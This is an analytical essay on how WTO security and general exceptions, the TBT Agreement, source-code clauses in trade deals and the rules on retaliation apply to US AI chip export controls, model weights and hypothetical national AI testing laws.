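Until recently, American export law also treated renting out computing power differently from exporting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A data centre abroad could therefore rent a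 Chinese company access to chips that nobody could ship to that company without a licence.

### Model weights

It is unclear which agreement applies to model weights. Weights on a disk cross the border inside a physical good, but downloaded weights could count as a good in electronic form or as a service, and WTO members have never settled which. The question was less pressing during the years when members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That moratorium has now lapsed, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the Council made no decision about it at a two-day meeting.

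If weights are goods, Article XI forbids export bans on them, though the security exception for military supplies may excuse such a ban. If they are services, governments have made fewer commitments. Weights could also be treated as technology under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, but that agreement mainly obliges governments to protect owners' rights, not to let technology leave the country. In DS615, China argues that a patent owner's right to sell or license the patent implies such a duty. That argument would fit weights poorly because companies protect them mainly by keeping them secret.

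The security exception in the intellectual property agreement copies the GATT's reference to "goods and materials", so its provision on military supplies does not clearly cover anything intangible. The agreement between Canada and the European Union avoids this problem by mentioning technology. Until members settle the matter, the uncertainty probably favours a government that restricts model weights, because it needs an exception only if it has broken an obligation.

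The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, gave model weights their own export classification, code 4E091, in the technology section of the US export control list. BIS never enforced the scheme and removed the code in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For software generally, BIS has treated a download from abroad as an export, but not remote use of a program on an American server, provided the user cannot download the program or receive controlled technology. If the same approach applied to AI models, sending the weights abroad would be an export, but using them on an American server to answer a foreign customer's questions would not.

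### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that removed the code for model weights also closed much of the gap for rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so the agency collects public comments while it is already in force. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) sets out the rule's terms and uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier rules called AI.

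Its main provision requires a licence from anyone who knowingly exports or transfers advanced chips for use in a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used model from 2022, would reach it.

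BIS will decide applications case by case. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence, and one that takes them on later will need a licence at that point. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Another provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

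Although the main provision targets a service, BIS attached its condition to the export of the chip. The GATT therefore applies, and the most obvious complainants are the countries hosting the data centres. Malaysia could argue under Article XI that the United States is restricting chip exports to it, and under Article I that Japan gets better treatment. China would probably have to expand DS615 again to cover the new rule.

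The United States could defend the main provision most convincingly under the military-supply limb. BIS explains that large amounts of computing power can train models that help develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage. The threshold exempts small customers, and case-by-case review allows officials to approve civilian projects. The exemption for recommender systems suggests BIS tried to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones.

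But that exemption covers only one kind of civilian use. A Chinese drug company that rented enough chips to design medicines would still be restricted, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and not on any connection with an army. The word "indirectly" would also have to cover a long supply chain, in which the chip goes to a data centre in Malaysia, which sells computing time to a Chinese company, which trains a model that an army may or may not adopt. Some of the threats that BIS lists, such as "algorithmic theft", do not involve supplying an army.

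China would also look for signs of a commercial motive. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the congressional committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". That resembles China's accusation in DS615, but it is weak evidence because Moolenaar did not write the rule and a government may want a lead in AI for military reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

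The licence requirement for the five countries is harder to defend under the same limb. It applies even to a Brazilian bank with no Chinese customers, which does not buy chips to supply an army, even if someone might divert them. The best American argument rests on the words "relating to" in Article XXI(b). A system for finding the few shipments that reach an army arguably relates to military supply, even if most of the shipments it checks are legitimate. The exemption for American companies weakens this argument because it gives American cloud providers an advantage over their local competitors, although Washington can also supervise American companies more easily.

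The emergency limb would cover both provisions more easily, but only if the United States could show an emergency in its relations with China. It would not need a separate quarrel with Brazil or Singapore, since the Russian restrictions that the 2019 panel upheld also affected trade with Kazakhstan.

The remaining parts of Article XXI offer little support for chip controls. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, but the exception for nuclear materials does not cover chips. Svetlicinii and Su cite scholars who argued that Japan could defend its export controls under paragraph (c), on United Nations obligations, because Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires states to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. Controls on general-purpose computing for almost any large Chinese company go well beyond what the resolution requires.

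If Malaysia complained under the GATS that its data-centre companies were treated worse than Japanese ones, the United States could invoke the security exception in Article XIV bis. The main provision fits that exception somewhat better than it fits the GATT's, because the service goes directly from the data centre to the Chinese customer. The United States would still have to show that the customer was buying the service to supply an army.

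BIS also warns that the Commerce Department may act against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and the measures it would consider include import restrictions. These would be the hardest to justify under the military-supply limb. A ban on Malaysian furniture, for example, would put pressure on Malaysia's government, but the furniture is not traded to supply a military.

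## Safety as a separate ground for exemption

Many AI rules have nothing to do with armies. Suppose Malaysia required an independent laboratory to test every advanced AI model before anyone could sell it there. The laboratory would check whether the model helped people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and whether it gave dangerous answers to medical questions. The developer would have to give the laboratory access to the model's weights.

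Article XXI would be a weak defence for this law. Most of the trade falls outside the military-supply limb because the developers sell to businesses and the public, and Malaysia has no emergency in its relations with the United States, where many of the developers are based. It is also doubtful whether the whole law protects an essential security interest, which the 2019 panel tied to outside threats and order at home. That would cover stopping a terrorist from making a pathogen, but not stopping a chatbot from recommending the wrong dose of a drug. Malaysia also belongs to the CPTPP, whose security exception has no list of circumstances, but it would probably still have to believe in good faith that medical errors threatened its security.

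Malaysia would need the general exceptions in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV to justify most of what the law does. These exceptions cover a wider range of aims than the security exception, but their conditions are stricter and a panel reviews every condition.

### Aim, necessity and fair application

Panels apply three tests in order, and the government that invokes a general exception must pass all of them.

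First, the measure must serve a listed aim. The list in Article XX includes protecting public morals, protecting the life or health of humans, animals and plants, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. The services list in Article XIV adds public order, but only where a fundamental interest of society is seriously threatened. It also covers measures that enforce laws on fraud, privacy and safety, provided those laws do not breach the GATS. Neither list mentions technological risk. A rule against AI-written political propaganda, for example, would have to be justified as protecting public morals or public order.

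Second, for most aims the measure must be "necessary". A panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. According to *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022), early rulings in effect required the defending government to prove that no such alternative existed, but the Appellate Body later made the complainant responsible for proposing one. The alternative must be reasonably available and protect people just as well. Conservation measures face the looser test of "relating to" their aim.

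Third, the government must apply the measure fairly. The opening paragraph of each article, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, rules out disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. A government with a good reason for its law can still lose because of how it treats different suppliers.

### Asbestos and online gambling

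In 1997 France banned the manufacture, sale and import of asbestos, which causes cancer, and Canada challenged the ban. The ban clearly concerned human health, so the dispute was about whether it was necessary. Canada argued that France could have allowed asbestos use under safe handling rules. The Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that France was entitled to choose its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and safe handling would have left some of the risk. The panel had already found that France applied the ban fairly.

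The Appellate Body also held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. That would help a government regulating AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are.

The United States did less well in *US – Gambling*, a services case. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with many online betting companies, complained in 2003 about US federal laws against remote gambling. The United States had promised in its GATS schedule to open "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers. The US government said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the promise covered gambling and that a ban amounted to a quota of zero.

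The United States then argued that its laws protected public morals and public order from organised crime, money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel accepted this aim but thought the ban unnecessary, because the United States had not tried to negotiate a solution with Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed and found the laws necessary, reasoning that talks that might fail are not an alternative a government can use. But a federal statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets across state lines, and the United States failed the test of fair application because it could not show that it applied its ban equally to those companies. An AI law that exempted local developers could be challenged on the same ground.

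### Two successes in 48 attempts

Rangel's study is the most detailed recent count of how often governments have succeeded in using the general exceptions for goods or services. It was a project of Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against many of these trade rules. Rangel found 48 attempts between 1995 and 2021, of which two succeeded. The count includes only cases where the final tribunal found a breach of some WTO rule. It treats joined complaints as one case and leaves out defences that the tribunals did not examine thoroughly.

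Tribunals dismissed eight of the 48 defences as irrelevant or inadmissible. Of the remaining 40, nine failed on the aim, 17 on the "necessary" or "relating to" test and 12 on the chapeau. The two that succeeded defended American conservation measures, one on shrimp and the other on tuna. The United States had lost an earlier round of each dispute and changed its rules before it won.

The 96% failure rate makes these defences look a little weaker than they are. Rangel writes that health defences "have been totally shut down", but the Appellate Body endorsed France's in the asbestos case. Rangel leaves that case out because the Appellate Body also found that France had broken no rule, since asbestos and its substitutes were not "like" products. Governments also have little reason to challenge a law that they expect a panel to uphold, so the laws that are challenged tend to be harder to defend.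 Rangel compares the 96% with the roughly 91% of all WTO cases that defending governments lose, but the gap means little because the 48 cases behind the 96% include only those where the tribunal had already found a breach.

Still, in 26 years no government in the count successfully defended an otherwise unlawful measure on grounds of health, morals or public order. The necessity test was a big part of the reason. Rangel calculates that 61% of the defences subject to that test failed it, compared with 37.5% for the "relating to" test.

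### When an AI rule is a technical regulation

A safety rule for goods may also fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers technical regulations and conformity assessment. Technical regulations are mandatory rules about the characteristics of an identifiable product or related production methods. The Appellate Body treated the French ban as a technical regulation because it required products not to contain asbestos. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada Gazette, Part I, Volume 154, Number 34* (2020) defines conformity assessment as any procedure for determining whether a product meets the relevant requirements.

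Under the TBT Agreement, a rule that household robots must stop when their owners tell them to would be a technical regulation, and a compulsory test of the stop function would be conformity assessment. A rule that AI companies must appoint a safety officer would probably be neither, since it regulates the company rather than the product. A model that customers use only over the internet looks like a service, which the agreement does not cover.

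Under Article 2.2 of the agreement, a technical regulation must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". A panel must consider the harm that could follow if the government did not meet its objective. Similarly, conformity assessment must be no stricter than a government needs to be adequately confident that products comply.

Article 2.2 is in some ways more favourable to regulators than Article XX. Its list of objectives is open-ended and expressly includes human safety and national security. The complainant has to prove that the regulation restricts trade too much, and a regulation based on a relevant international standard is presumed acceptable. But a government that breaches the TBT Agreement may not be able to use Article XX as a defence. Most of the eight defences that Rangel lists as inadmissible concerned measures covered by this agreement or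 by the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health.

### The testing law under WTO rules

Malaysia might not need an exception. If developers sell their models as online services, Malaysia breaks a market-access promise only if it listed the relevant sector and its law works like one of the prohibited limits, such as a quota. A test that any developer can take is not a quota. The law would be more vulnerable if it put foreign companies at a disadvantage or favoured some foreign countries over others. If the models come inside robots or servers, the TBT Agreement also applies.

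If a complainant did establish a breach, most of the law would pass the first test. Preventing biological attacks and bad medical advice protects human life. Preventing cyberattacks on hospitals would serve the same aim, while preventing attacks on shops would fit better under fraud or public order. Malaysia should therefore state which danger each part of the test addresses. If it defended everything as "AI safety", a panel would have to work out the aim itself.

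Necessity would be harder to show, especially for access to the weights. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, argue that auditors can assess a system more thoroughly when they can see more of it. They distinguish black-box testing, in which auditors only send the model questions and study its answers, from access to its weights and internal activity. They also warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving people false confidence in a system. These arguments would help Malaysia show that access to the weights contributes to its aim. But they acknowledge that experts still disagree about how much information auditors need, so the panel would hear evidence on both sides.

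The complainant would then propose alternatives. It could suggest black-box testing, but Malaysia could reject this by showing that auditors with access to the weights find dangers that such testing misses. Two other proposals would be harder to answer. The first is for Malaysia to accept results from competent laboratories abroad, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country. The second is for its auditors to examine the weights on the developer's own computers, under supervision. If the law instead required a copy of the weights to stay in Malaysia, it would probably fail, because it would restrict trade more and create another place from which criminals could steal them.

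Whether the measure satisfied the chapeau would then depend on its exemptions. If Malaysia exempted its own start-ups, or a model built by a state university, it would repeat the American mistake over horse racing. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would be legally safer, even if for now it covered only American and Chinese models, because Malaysia could justify the difference in treatment by the danger those models pose.

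### Clauses on source code

A law that complies with WTO rules can still breach more recent trade agreements, many of which prohibit governments from requiring a foreign company's source code as a condition of entering their market. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel, 2025) identifies 137 trade agreements with 537 provisions relevant to AI, about 60% of them binding. Its definition of relevance is broad and includes customs duties and data protection as well as source code.

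Negotiators introduced source-code clauses to stop governments from extracting technology from foreign companies. Jones and colleagues doubt that the clauses achieve much, partly because the governments that did this have not signed agreements containing them. However, Jones and colleagues also report that the European Union narrowed its plans for the AI Act to stay consistent with its own source-code commitments, well before the United States put tariff pressure on its digital rules.

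Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which the US government reproduces in *Digital Trade* (2023), is typical. It bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided there are safeguards against leaks. The chapter does not apply to government purchases, so a ministry can require access to the code of a system it buys.

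The WTO's plurilateral Agreement on Electronic Commerce has no such clause. According to Third World Network, the Biden administration had the provisions on source code and data flows removed from the draft. Jones and colleagues say the United States had withdrawn its support for such provisions in October 2023 to keep room for regulating AI and other technologies. eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026) reports that 66 WTO members adopted interim arrangements for the agreement on 28 March 2026 and hope to bring it into force by mid-2027. The United States did not join. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists Malaysia, China and the European Union among the participants. The agreement has no source-code commitment that would restrict them from testing one another's models or protect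 their developers.

By then the United States had returned to such clauses in its bilateral deals. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which also commits Malaysia to align with American export controls, has a much wider ban than the USMCA. Under Article 3.4, Malaysia may not require American companies to provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. But its exception for regulators is almost the same as the USMCA's and covers only source code and algorithms. Other exceptions let Malaysia demand access to software that runs critical infrastructure, require changes to code that breaks its laws, and protect its financial system. The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) omits those three and keeps only the exceptions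 for regulators and government purchases.

### Whether "a specific investigation" covers routine testing

Critics think the USMCA exception does not let regulators routinely inspect source code before a product goes on sale. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, says there is "no general exception for routine regulatory oversight". Jones and colleagues cite similar criticism that American agreements allow access only case by case and so leave no room for advance checks like those in the EU's AI Act. *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code*, a Tech Policy Press article on a similar proposed clause, goes further and says an agency would first have to prove a specific problem, though the USMCA's wording does not require that.

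The words "inspection" and "examination" support a broader reading. A lift inspector examines a specific lift without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and a regulator could examine a specific model in the same way. The structure of Article 19.16 also supports this reading. Its ban covers conditions for putting software on the market, so an exception that applied only after a sale would mostly permit things the ban doesn't cover. *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, defends the USMCA's digital rules as "sufficiently flexible" for changes in domestic law. Canada's official explanation of the article repeats the wording of the exception and does not settle the matter.

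The later digital trade agreement between Britain and Ukraine gives the critics some support. As Jones and colleagues quote it, the agreement omits the word "specific" and also lets a "designated conformity assessment body" demand source code. Its negotiators, who wanted to allow testing before sale, evidently saw a reason to use broader wording than the USMCA's, but the choices of two other governments are weak evidence of what the USMCA means.

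A panel would probably accept a regulator's request for the code of one named model under published criteria, even before the model's release. A standing duty on every developer to submit its code would be harder to defend, because it would make the word "specific" almost meaningless. The hypothetical law falls between the two, since it sets a general duty but applies it through separate tests. It is also weak under this wording because the company must make its code available "to the regulatory body", and an independent laboratory is not one unless it acts on the regulator's behalf.

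### The testing law under the source-code clauses

If Canada passed the same law, it would first argue that weights are not source code. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" and does not define source code. No programmer writes weights as a sequence of steps, so Canada would have a good argument. It could still lose, because computer scientists have no settled definition of source code and often use "code" to include machine-learning models, as Jones and colleagues report. If Canada lost both this argument and the one about specific examinations, it could then invoke the general exceptions, which the USMCA applies to its digital chapter.

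Malaysia would be in a worse position towards American companies. Weights are plainly "proprietary knowledge", so the ban in Article 3.4 covers them. If they are not source code or an algorithm expressed in it, the regulator exception does not apply to them, and Malaysia would lose its defence through the same argument that would free Canada from the ban. The agreement contains no general exceptions of its own. Article 7.1 recognises the parties' WTO rights to pursue "other public policy objectives", but it does not clearly excuse a breach of Article 3.4. For goods, the testing itself could also conflict with Article 2.2, which requires Malaysia to admit, without further requirements, American goods that have passed American conformity assessment.

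Malaysia could comply by exempting American developers and testing everyone else. China or the European Union could then complain at the WTO that Malaysia favoured American models over theirs, and Malaysia would struggle to justify the discrimination under the chapeau. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres but exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against it. The Appellate Body rejected that justification in 2007 because the exemption had nothing to do with protecting health. A promise to the United States would be an equally poor reason for leaving American models untested.

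### Drafting changes that would help

Malaysia would benefit most from making the regulator exception as wide as the ban. If Article 3.4 protects all proprietary knowledge, the exception should let regulators inspect all of it, including weights. Jones and colleagues would go further and remove source-code clauses altogether, relying on trade secret law to protect developers. If the clauses stay, they recommend a narrow definition of source code and an exception that depends on a test's function rather than who performs it. An exception for assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator would cover the independent laboratory. Adding the words "before or after sale" would settle the dispute over routine testing.

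Governments could also agree in advance that certain laws are necessary. In Annex 19-A of the USMCA, the parties agreed that an American law against online sex trafficking is necessary to protect public morals. A similar annex for AI could name testing laws that meet agreed conditions, such as secure handling of weights and acceptance of competent foreign tests. Governments would then not have to prove that those laws are necessary, which is the stage at which most defences have failed. The chapeau would still apply, so the annex would not protect a government that tested only foreign models.

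General statements about regulation would help less. The trade agreement between the European Union and Singapore reaffirms each side's right to regulate for aims that include "safety", according to *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024). This would help Malaysia show that its aim was legitimate, but that is the easiest test for it to pass. The EU's agreement with New Zealand directs tribunals to interpret the exceptions to its data-flow rules in light of "the evolutionary nature of the digital technologies", as quoted in *General vs. Specific Non-Discrimination Obligations and Exceptions in Digital Trade* (2022). A similar instruction might persuade a panel to treat weights like source code, but a government could not be sure of that when writing its law.

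Rangel proposes letting each government judge for itself whether a measure is necessary, and requiring the complainant to prove unfair discrimination. Both changes would make Malaysia's testing law much easier to defend. The second seems better, because a complainant can usually find out whom a law exempts, and a panel could still strike down a law that used safety as a pretext. Under the first, Malaysia could keep its tests, but another country could demand model weights that its auditors did not need and pass them to local competitors, a practice that source-code clauses were meant to stop.

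## Three kinds of retaliation

A government whose measure passes every legal test may still face heavy retaliation, because those tests govern only some of the ways another country can respond. That country can retaliate with the WTO's permission after winning a case. It can also rebalance, which means withdrawing trade concessions of equal value without first proving that the measure is unlawful. Or it can retaliate outside the rules, for example by delaying licences or halting purchases, perhaps without ever admitting it.

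### Authorised retaliation

A winning government can ask for permission to retaliate once the loser has missed its deadline to comply and the two have failed to agree on compensation. Article 22.3 of the WTO's dispute rules limits where it may retaliate. The government should first suspend obligations in the sector where it suffered the breach. If that is not "practicable or effective", it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if other sectors would not work either and "the circumstances are serious enough". Trade lawyers call both moves cross-retaliation.

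The rules treat all goods as a single sector. They divide services into eleven sectors and treat each main type of intellectual property right, such as copyright or patents, as its own sector. So a country that won a case about chips could raise its duties on cars or soybeans without cross-retaliating. It could perhaps restrict mineral exports too, since members may suspend "concessions or other obligations", and the ban on export restrictions is an obligation.

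The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal. They can check whether the winner followed the order in Article 22.3, but otherwise they may not judge its choice of targets. The retaliation must stop once the loser removes the measure or the two sides settle. It does not make up for trade lost before the deadline.

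Arbitrators often allow far less retaliation than the winner sought. In a dispute that the European Union began in 2019 over American duties on Spanish olives, the EU sought about $30 million and the arbitrators allowed $13.64 million, Third World Network reports. The harm from chip controls would be harder to value, because arbitrators usually estimate how much the winner would have exported, while China's complaint is about goods it could not buy. There is also no obvious price for a model that a Chinese company did not train because it lacked the chips.

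Few disputes reach authorised retaliation. Vidigal and Coelho (2025), in *Enforcing Trade Rules Without a Sheriff*, count 25 authorisations and 199 adopted original panel reports between 1996 and 2020, and two more authorisations in 2022.

### Bananas, gambling and cotton

Arbitrators have allowed three developing countries to retaliate against intellectual property for a breach in goods or services. Ecuador was the first, after it won a case against European import rules for bananas. In November 1999 it asked to retaliate for $450 million across goods, services and intellectual property, according to the WTO's *European Communities* (2017). The European Commission's *European Communities import regime bananas* records that it received permission for $201.6 million in May 2000. Much of what Ecuador bought from Europe was machinery and materials that its own industries needed, so duties on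 those goods would have hurt Ecuador more than Europe. But Ecuador had not used its right to retaliate against intellectual property by October 2008, according to IP-Watch's *Panel* (2008). The United States, which won the same dispute and had permission for $191.4 million, imposed duties on European goods.

Antigua had even less to retaliate with after it won its gambling case. It asked for about $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million, largely because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. They let Antigua retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights. Antigua did not ask WTO members for formal authorisation until December 2012 and received it the following month. IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013) reports that Antigua told members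 it had lost billions of dollars and thousands of jobs and had never received a settlement offer. Antigua also rejected the American charge that the plan amounted to piracy.

Vidigal and Coelho report that neither country obtained compensation or prompt compliance through its authorisation. Suspending intellectual property rights can conflict with other treaties and with rights that owners already hold under domestic law. Keeping the suspension within the permitted sum is also hard, because someone has to value every unlicensed copy.

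Brazil did better in its case against American cotton subsidies. It asked for almost $3 billion a year, according to *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program* (Schnepf, 2010). In August 2009 the arbitrators awarded a fixed $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies and a variable amount for the rest. Third World Economics identifies the first group as marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments. According to USTR, the total was $294.7 million on the figures the arbitrators examined.

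The arbitrators let Brazil cross-retaliate, in services or intellectual property, only for the amount above a threshold adjusted each year. They judged that Brazil could retaliate effectively against goods alone up to that threshold. The threshold for 2007 was $409.7 million, more than the whole award. But American subsidies grew, and by March 2010 the formula allowed Brazil $829 million in retaliation against a threshold of $591 million, leaving $238 million for cross-retaliation.

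Brazil then published a list of American goods, including cars, cosmetics and cotton fabrics, that would face higher duties from 7 April 2010. At the same time it opened a public consultation on suspending intellectual property rights, including patents on medicines and copyright in software. The two governments reached an outline deal the day before the duties were to start. The United States agreed to limit its subsidies, to recognise the state of Santa Catarina as free of certain livestock diseases, and to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farming.

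The deal held for about three years. In October 2013 the United States stopped paying, and Brazil restarted its procedure for suspending intellectual property rights. Congress still passed a new farm law with new cotton subsidies. Under the final settlement of October 2014, Brazil gave up retaliation and further litigation in the dispute in exchange for a last payment of $300 million. The Hagstrom Report's *Total cotton payments over $800 million* (2014) quotes a US Agriculture Department spokesman who put the total payments at $805.5 million, slightly less than the value of trade that Brazil could have retaliated against in a single year.

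In all three cases, permission to retaliate helped the winner only to the extent that it could credibly threaten to use it. China could easily make a credible threat against American goods, so it would struggle to convince arbitrators that it also needed to suspend American patents or copyrights.

A government can now block authorised retaliation by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is vacant and cannot hear cases, and some countries have changed their own laws in response. A 2022 Brazilian law lets the government retaliate without the WTO's permission if a panel has upheld at least part of Brazil's complaint, the other side has appealed to the vacant body, and sixty days have passed since Brazil gave notice. The retaliation may not exceed the harm, and it would still break WTO rules. Brazil could not use this law against a government whose security exception the panel had fully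 accepted, but its later Economic Reciprocity Law allows retaliation without a panel ruling.

### Rebalancing without a ruling

When the United States imposed duties on steel and aluminium in 2018, several trading partners responded within months with duties on American goods. China's covered fruit, nuts, wine and pork, among other products. None of these partners had a WTO ruling, and getting one through the ordinary procedure would have taken years.

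China and the others relied on the rules for safeguards against import surges. A government may use a safeguard against exporters who have done nothing wrong, so the rules require it to try to preserve the balance of concessions by offering something in return. If the two sides cannot agree, the exporting country may suspend "substantially equivalent" concessions of its own. Sometimes it must wait three years, but it does not need a ruling. These countries argued that the American duties were safeguards, whatever Washington called them, because the duties protected a domestic industry from imports.

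The United States challenged the counter-tariffs in seven separate cases, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WTO Turks Retaliatory Tariffs on US Goods Dismissed*. The panel on China's counter-tariffs reported in August 2023. The safeguards agreement does not apply to measures that a government takes "pursuant to" other parts of the GATT, and both sides accepted that China had no right to rebalance unless there was a safeguard. The dispute therefore depended on the meaning of "pursuant to".

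China argued that a measure is pursuant to Article XXI only if it meets that article's conditions. Eight months before this panel's report was published, another panel had held that the steel duties did not meet them. But this panel distinguished which rules apply to a measure from whether the measure complies with them. It decided that the safeguards agreement does not apply to a measure taken under Article XXI, "irrespective of whether the measures are consistent with" that article. China also objected that a right to respond within months would be useless if a panel first had to confirm that there was a safeguard. The panel replied that no ruling is needed when the two sides agree, but that it had to decide the question once they had brought it a dispute.

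The panel then looked for evidence that the United States had acted under the security exception. The American statute required a finding about national security, the US duties covered products with defence uses, and the United States had cited Article XXI to WTO committees. China produced a memorandum in which the US defence secretary wrote that imports did not affect the Pentagon's ability to get the steel and aluminium it needed. The panel thought this relevant to whether the US duties satisfied Article XXI, but not to whether the United States had acted under it. Once its safeguards argument failed, China had no other defence, and the panel found that China's duties discriminated against American goods and exceeded its tariff limits.

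Türkiye lost for the same reasons in December 2023. A WTO panel found that its duties on 479 categories of American goods broke the same two articles of the GATT.

So the United States lost on the security exception but still benefited from invoking it. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The thin line between consistent with GATT Article XXI and pursuant to* (2023) compares the two results, and CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes the ruling against China as the first American win after four defeats over the steel and aluminium duties. If later panels follow this reasoning, an exception can block rebalancing even when it fails as a defence. The government only has to show that it really acted on security grounds, which is a much easier test than Article XXI's.

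The panels read the text carefully, but their rulings leave a gap. A country facing a safeguard can respond without a ruling, while one facing an unjustified security measure must litigate first, even though the second has more cause for complaint. The South China Morning Post's *WTO finds China acted 'inconsistently' by imposing additional duties* quotes American officials as saying the panel "rightly rejected" the idea that security duties "may be 'rebalanced' under WTO rules". But sixteen months later, the United States proposed a right to withdraw tariff concessions in response to security measures, in exchange for ending panel review.

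China appealed in September 2023, and Mondaq's *United States challenges Chinese additional customs duty at WTO* notes that the appeal stopped enforcement of the ruling. The United States had already appealed the ruling against its steel duties, so both governments could keep duties that a panel had ruled against.

Against chip controls, the safeguards argument would be weaker still. A safeguard is a barrier to imports, and the United States is restricting exports.

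### Complaints without a breach

A third route, between a full legal challenge and doing nothing, is a non-violation complaint. A government argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement, whether or not the measure breaks any rule. Suppose a country agrees to remove its duty on a product, then starts subsidizing its own producers, which keeps foreign sales as low as before. The subsidy may be lawful, but the exporters have lost the sales their government bargained for.

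Under Article 26 of the dispute rules, the complainant must give a detailed justification. If it wins, the other government has "no obligation to withdraw the measure". The panel recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which may include compensation. Either side can ask an arbitrator to estimate the loss and suggest a settlement, but the suggestion is not binding.

This suits the American position on security, because a panel could deal with the economic damage without asking whether the measure was justified. Maruyama and Wolff write that the United States has hinted that security disputes belong in this procedure but has never explained how that would work. Governments have seldom used the procedure. In the best-known WTO case of this type, the United States complained about Japan's market for photographic film and lost in 1998.

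The nearest precedent involving a security measure is discouraging. When Nicaragua complained about the American trade embargo of 1985, the GATT's members set up a panel but barred it from examining whether Article XXI justified the embargo. The panel considered whether the embargo had nonetheless deprived Nicaragua of benefits under the GATT. It decided not to propose a ruling, partly because the embargo had already ended trade between the two countries, so permission to retaliate would have been useless.

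China still has plenty of trade to withhold, but its complaint would face another difficulty, because successful complaints have mostly come from exporters who lost the value of a tariff concession. A steel exporter hit by a security duty would have a much more conventional case. China would be complaining as a buyer, since the October 2022 US rule restricts sales of American chips to China. It would have to show that it could reasonably expect to keep buying the most advanced American processors, even though the United States was already restricting sales of powerful computers to China when China joined the WTO in 2001.

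If such a complaint succeeded and the governments did not agree on an adjustment, members could apparently authorise retaliation. Article 22.3 refers to sectors in which a panel has found a violation "or other nullification or impairment", and the second phrase covers harm without a breach. A valid exception would not defeat such a claim, because the complainant would not be alleging that the measure was unlawful. But the respondent could still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

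### Retaliation outside the rules

Article 23 of the dispute rules forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to suspend obligations in response without permission. A government that does not want to wait can get round this by never presenting its action as a response. Its officials may take longer over licences, report pests in a shipment of fruit or inspect every container. State-owned companies may stop placing orders, and private companies may infer that they should do the same.

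China's treatment of Australia shows how much a WTO challenge depends on whether the retaliation is in writing. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed published duties on Australian barley and wine. Chinese buyers also stopped ordering Australian coal, and customs officers held up live lobsters. Australia challenged the barley and wine duties at the WTO but brought no case over the coal or the lobsters.

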